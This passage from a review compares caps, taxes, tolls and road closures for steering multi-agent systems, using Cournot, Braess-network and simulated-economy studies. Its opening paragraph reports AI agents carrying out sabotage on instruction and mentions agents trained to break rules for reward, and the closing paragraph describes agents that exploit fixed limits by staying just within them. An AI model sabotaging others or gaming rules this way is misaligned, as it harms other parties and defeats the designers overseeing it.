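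The comparison with Claude's rules gave the evolved rules an advantage. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they published describes the game without mentioning the score. Claude also had only one attempt, while the evolved rules went through up to 30 rounds of feedback in the same game later used to judge them. The search was unreliable when it used a single population of rules, with best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536 in three runs. Two runs that each used three populations, which exchanged their best rules, reached 0.530 and 0.577.

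The agents also readily followed harmful rules. When told to sabotage their opponents, they spent about a third of their actions on aggression. This suggests that the models mostly followed the prompt. It is little evidence of how agents would behave if they had learned through training to break a rule whenever doing so increases their reward. For those agents, a designer should remove the attack and steal tools as well as write the rule.

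Permissions have gaps too, because a general tool can do many things. An agent without a payment tool may still be able to pay through a web browser. Firms that can't exchange messages can signal to each other through the quantities they produce. Text is even harder to restrict. As Oesterle notes, the effect of a message depends on its meaning, and no list of allowed sentences could cover every harmless one. Permissions therefore work best with narrow tools, such as one that can pay only approved recipients up to a fixed amount.

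## Reward changes and restrictions compared on the same problems

Most experiments on explicit reward shaping use different games from the experiments on restrictions, so a designer can't use their results to choose between the two methods. Markets and road networks are exceptions, because a designer can compare charging for the harmful action with limiting it in the same setting.

A fair comparison measures welfare in the original rewards. It also records fines and bonuses separately, along with who receives them, because a fine returned to the agents causes the group no net loss, while one that disappears does. It includes how outcomes differ between agents, since two methods with the same average outcome can produce very different results for individual agents.

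### A cap or a tax on two firms

In the Cournot game, two firms choose at the same time how much to produce. Suppose the price is 120 minus their total output and each unit costs 12 to make. A firm that makes q₁ while its rival makes q₂ then earns

q₁ × (108 − q₁ − q₂).

Firm 1's best output is 54 − q₂/2, where q₂ is firm 2's output, so the only equilibrium is for both firms to make 36 units and earn 1,296 each. Their combined profit is highest when they make 54 units in total, which earns each firm 1,458 if they split production equally. But a firm whose rival makes 27 can earn 1,640 by making 40.5, so an agreement to make 27 each wouldn't hold without enforcement.

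The designer can cap each firm's output at 27 units, as Oesterle suggests, or tax each unit. The right tax is 27 per unit, because an extra unit lowers the price by 1 on each of the 27 units the rival sells. A bonus of 27 for every unit below 36 has the same effect.

| Intervention | Output per firm | Profit per firm before payments | What each firm ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
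| Cap of 27 units | 27 | 1,458 | 1,458 |
| Tax of 27 per unit, kept by the designer | 27 | 1,458 | 729 |
| Tax of 27 per unit, paid to the rival | 27 | 1,458 | 1,458 |
| Bonus of 27 per unit below 36 | 27 | 1,458 | 1,701 |

All four interventions change the firms' behaviour in the same way, so welfare measured by the original rewards is the same for each. The values in the last column differ only because of who pays. A designer who looked only at that column would conclude that bonuses work best and taxes do harm.

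The tax's effect also depends on how the designer returns the money. If each firm gets back what it paid, the tax has no effect. If the firms share the revenue equally, each recovers half of its own payment, and the tax has to double to 54 to have the same effect. Paying each firm's tax to its rival avoids the problem, because a firm can't increase what it receives by producing more.

A badly chosen restriction can also fail in this game. AROGU, the search method that Oesterle and Sharon published in 2023, bans only outputs between 27 and 54. This is the least restrictive ban that makes it an equilibrium for both firms to make 27. But when one firm makes 27, the other earns 1,458 whether it makes 27 or 54, so it is also an equilibrium for one firm to make 27 and the other 54. The firms then earn 2,187 in total, less than the 2,592 they earn without any restriction. Extending the ban slightly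 above 54 removes this equilibrium, and so does a simple cap on output.

None of these figures includes the buyers, who aren't agents in the game. Buyers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and the price. Here, that gain is half the square of total output, or 2,592 without an intervention and 1,458 with the cap. The cap therefore costs buyers 1,134 and earns the firms only 324 more, so the designer is in effect enforcing a cartel. A designer who cares about people outside the game has to include them in the measure before choosing between a cap and a tax.

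### When the designer has the costs wrong

The cap and the tax are equally good only if the designer knows the firms' costs. Suppose the designer sets both at 27, expecting a unit cost of 12, but the true cost is different. The next table gives each firm's profit, assuming its tax goes to its rival.

| True cost per unit | No intervention | Cap of 27 | Tax of 27, returned | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
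| 0 | 1,600 | 1,782 | 1,798 | 1,800 |
| 12 | 1,296 | 1,458 | 1,458 | 1,458 |
| 60 | 400 | 400 | 418 | 450 |
| 80 | 178 | 178 | 136 | 200 |

At a cost of 60, each firm would make only 20 units without any intervention, so the cap has no effect. The tax does reduce output, to 11 units per firm, but this is below the best output of 15.

The tax does better than the cap when costs are somewhat lower or higher than expected because taxed firms can still respond to their true costs. If the cost falls from 12 to 0, the best output per firm rises by 3 units. Taxed firms raise theirs by 4, which is 1 unit too many, while capped firms can't raise theirs and end up 3 units short. As long as the cap binds, taxed firms are a third as far from the best output as capped firms. The lost profit grows with the square of that distance, so taxed firms lose a ninth as much.

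The advantage reverses if the designer's estimate is far too low. Above a cost of 66, the tax reduces output so much that the firms would do better with no intervention, and above 93 it stops production. A cap that is too high has no effect, so a cap is the safer choice when the error is in this direction.

Economists have long studied this choice. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a planner with complete knowledge can get the same result by setting a price or by ordering a quantity, and needs the same information for either. When costs are uncertain, usually neither is exactly right, and the planner has to judge which is likely to come closer to the best result.

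A limit sometimes works better than a price. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. A planner could offer airlines a price per flight and let them decide how many to fly, but too few flights would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless. Ordering the flights is safer, even if some cost more than necessary. The same reasoning favours a limit in the shared orchard described earlier, where picking the last apple ends the supply for good. A tax on picking might be slightly too low, and the designer would find out only after the trees had died.

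The choice between a tax and a rule can also depend on what the designer can measure. A tax per unit requires measuring how much each agent does, while some rules need only a yes-or-no check. Weitzman gives the example of an open-pit mine, where seeping pollution is very hard to measure but an inspector can easily check whether the required equipment is installed. On a software platform, it may be much easier to detect that an agent called a forbidden tool than to estimate how much harm the call did.

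A designer who could adjust the tax or cap instantly as costs changed would have no reason to prefer one to the other, but learning agents need time to settle after each change.

### Why theory favours tolls

In the road network described earlier, closing the shortcut cuts everyone's journey from 17 to 15, but the average would be 14.92 if the shortcut stayed open and only one driver in six took it. Tolls can produce that split, provided all drivers value money equally.

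The standard method is marginal-cost tolling, which charges each driver for the delay they cause others. In this network, the toll on each of the two congested roads is 6 × the share of drivers using it. When one driver in six takes the shortcut, 7/12 of all drivers use each congested road, so each toll is 3.5. A driver on the shortcut has a travel time of 12 and pays two tolls, for a total of 19. A driver on either of the other routes has a travel time of 15.5 and pays one toll, also totaling 19. No driver gains by switching, so the best split is now an equilibrium.

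A designer can get nearly the same result by placing the toll differently. In the table, one unit of toll equals one unit of time.

| Intervention | Average journey | Average toll paid | Journey plus toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Shortcut closed | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Marginal-cost tolls on the congested roads | 14.92 | 4.08 | 19 |
| Toll of 3.5 on the shortcut only | 14.92 | 0.58 | 15.5 |
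| Toll of slightly more than 4 on the shortcut only | 15 | 0 | 15 |

If drivers get the toll money back in equal shares, the tolls that produce the best split do slightly better than closing the shortcut. If the money is lost, marginal-cost tolls leave drivers worse off than no intervention. A different toll avoids this problem. Charging slightly more than 4 on the shortcut has the same effect as closing it, because nobody takes the shortcut and so nobody pays.

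Marginal-cost tolling can't produce that solution. The shortcut takes the same time however many drivers use it, so drivers there don't delay each other and the toll is zero. The scheme therefore has to discourage use of the shortcut by charging for the roads on either side of it, which drivers on other routes also need. Oesterle calls this "proxy-tolling".

### Closures against tolls in simulated traffic

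Oesterle, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *RAISE the Bar*, compared road closures with Δ-tolling, an automatic version of marginal-cost tolling. Its basic formula for the toll on a road is

d × (current travel time − travel time when the road is empty),

where d describes how steeply travel time rises with traffic (d = 1 means in a straight line). At each step, the toll moves part of the way from its old value toward this one, which prevents sudden jumps. The method needs no map of the drivers' journeys and no search for good tolls, only the current congestion on each road.

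Simulated cars moved through the network step by step. At every junction, each car worked out its best route from the current travel times and tolls. The researchers randomly gave each car a "value of money" of 0, 1, 2 or 5, which set how much tolls affected its choice of route. A car with a value of 2 treated a toll of 1 like two extra steps of travel, and a car with a value of 0 ignored tolls.

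The first network was a random graph with 59 junctions. In ten runs, closing one road and Δ-tolling each reduced the average travel time by about 3%. Both methods also reduced travel times on two other random graphs, with 50 and 34 junctions.

The second set of networks extended the Braess network in up to 20 stages, so that journeys between different places required different closures. Both methods reduced travel times here too, but closures reduced them by a few percentage points more. When the researchers added the tolls to the travel times, tolling did much worse.

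This is only moderate evidence for closures. The researchers searched for a random graph on which closing a single road helps, so the experiment can't show how often closures would help on an ordinary network. They also knew the good closures in advance on every network, whereas Δ-tolling had to set its charges from the traffic it observed. That it matched a hand-picked closure on the 59-junction graph is a good result for tolling. (The thesis version of the study also gives conflicting settings for this graph, with 56 cars in the main text and 31 in the appendix.)

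The comparison of total costs counts every toll as lost money. Oesterle describes the tolls as reward that the designer has to invest, but tolls raise money, which a city could return to drivers or spend on buses. Total cost is the right measure for a driver who gets none of the money back, and travel time is the right one if drivers get it back in equal shares.

### Agents that value money differently

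The experiment's stronger finding is that tolls were less fair than closures, because cars that valued money more had longer journeys. On the 59-junction graph with tolls, a car's average journey grew by 0.74 steps for each unit of its value of money. Cars with a value of 5 therefore travelled almost 4 steps further than cars that ignored tolls, on journeys that averaged roughly 17 steps. The increases on the other two random graphs were 0.52 and 0.51 steps per unit. With a closure or no intervention, the value of money made practically no difference to journey length.

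The small Braess network shows where the gap comes from. Suppose drivers are split equally among the four values and the designer uses marginal-cost tolls. The drivers who ignore tolls all take the shortcut and travel for 12.5. All the others avoid it and travel for 15.75. The average journey of 14.94 is slightly shorter than the 15 with the closure, but three quarters of drivers travel for longer than they would with the closure and also pay tolls.

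People who care least about a toll are often those with the most money, so tolls can give richer drivers faster journeys while poorer drivers get slower ones. But on the larger extended Braess networks, the cars that placed a low value on money, and so cared least about tolls, had the longer journeys. A designer therefore can't tell from the toll formula alone which group will lose, and has to measure each group's journeys separately.

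Fines and bonuses have the same problem when agents from different owners have different reward scales. In a simulator, the designer can rescale the rewards, which restores the theoretical advantage of tolls.

Equal treatment by this measure means only that agents who value money differently have similar journeys. A closure can still be unfair in other ways. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute warns that restrictions on car traffic can be unfair to people who have no other way to travel. One common rule bans cars with odd and even number plates on alternate days. It applies equally to every car, but a commuter with a good train service loses much less than one without. The equivalent check for artificial agents is whether each one still has a reasonable alternative after an action is removed.

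### When the drivers have to learn

The cars in the traffic experiment planned their routes from accurate travel times. Agents that learn by trial and error may behave differently even before anyone intervenes. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) cites earlier work in which learners on the Braess network had clearly better journeys than fully rational drivers would. Learners that keep exploring don't all crowd onto the shortcut, so closing it might help less than the calculated change from 17 to 15. A designer should therefore compare both methods with what the learners do when left alone.

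Carissimo and colleagues also tried a method that changes neither the rewards nor the actions. Their agents were Q-learners, which keep an estimate of each action's value for every signal they might observe. A recommender predicted what each agent would do after each possible signal and chose which one to show it. This moved the group toward the best outcome, even with many agents. The recommender had more influence when it had more signals to choose from.

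Steering by signals works because the agents are imperfect. In the standard model with very many drivers, fully rational drivers would reach the same equilibrium whatever the recommendations were. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that learners guaranteed to find their best action in the long run couldn't be steered this way either. Tolls and closures don't depend on imperfect agents, because they change which action is best. Steering by signals also requires detailed knowledge of how each agent learns, so it mainly suits a designer who runs the agents or has a very good model of them.

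Learning speed is another source of unequal outcomes. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, studied commuters who start from two places and learn at different speeds. In a Braess network with 100 agents at each starting point, a new free link raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400, but in a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, new lines reduce this cost from 9,700 to 7,349 and then to 6,648.

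The gap in average travel cost between the two groups of metro commuters also shrinks at equilibrium, from 27 to 13.75 and then to 4.52. But in the simulations, faster learners gained more from new routes because they found them before the others adapted, so an expansion could both improve efficiency and widen inequality. Michailidis and colleagues added routes but didn't test closures or tolls, which also force agents to relearn their routes. A toll that changes at every step could keep slow learners at a disadvantage indefinitely. A designer should therefore compare groups throughout training as well as at the end.

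### Taxes and bans on agents that cannot adapt

A tax, like any change in reward, can't influence agents that don't adapt. For example, most of the agents in the main experiments of *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) followed fixed scripts, such as honest, opportunistic or deceptive behaviour. The paper simulates an economy in which agents propose deals to one another and software estimates the probability that each deal is harmful. It defines "toxicity" as the average of this probability over all accepted deals.

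Raising a tax on all transactions from 0% to 30% reduced welfare from 136 to 72, and toxicity rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. This is unsurprising because the scripted agents had the tax deducted but could not respond to it. The tax also applied equally to good and bad deals, so even learning agents would have had little reason to prefer the good ones.

A second policy, closer to a marginal-cost toll, charged agents for the harm that their deals were expected to cause. As the charge rose from none of the harm to all of it, welfare fell in an almost perfectly straight line from 262 to −67, by about 33 for each extra tenth of the harm, while toxicity stayed at 0.315. The agents were evidently making the same deals throughout, and only the amount of harm subtracted from welfare changed. The figure of 262 overstates welfare because it leaves out the harm.

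Results improved when part of the system could adapt. In a companion experiment with the full charge, Aiersilan and Savitt let the threshold for accepting deals adjust over time, which reduced toxicity by 34% and raised welfare by 137% compared with a fixed threshold. So the collapse in the main experiment isn't evidence against charging learning agents for harm.

Restrictions can work on scripted agents because they don't depend on the agents responding to them. The simulation included a "circuit breaker" that temporarily froze any agent whose deals had been too toxic.

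| Toxicity at which the circuit breaker freezes an agent | Average toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The limit of 0.35 reduced toxicity by about 8% compared with the loosest setting, but reduced welfare by about a quarter. The strictest limit was worse on both measures. Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict governance as a whole cut welfare by 40% without making the economy safer. That comparison is unreliable because the strictly governed economy had different payoffs and a different mix of agents, including an adversarial agent.

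Fixed limits become easier to exploit as agents become more capable. In one scenario, some agents followed a script that kept them just within the rules. That economy had the highest welfare of the seven tested, at 355, but also a toxicity of 0.353. An agent that learns could find the same strategy by itself, because a fixed limit, unlike a charge proportional to the harm, gives it no reason to do less harm once it complies.
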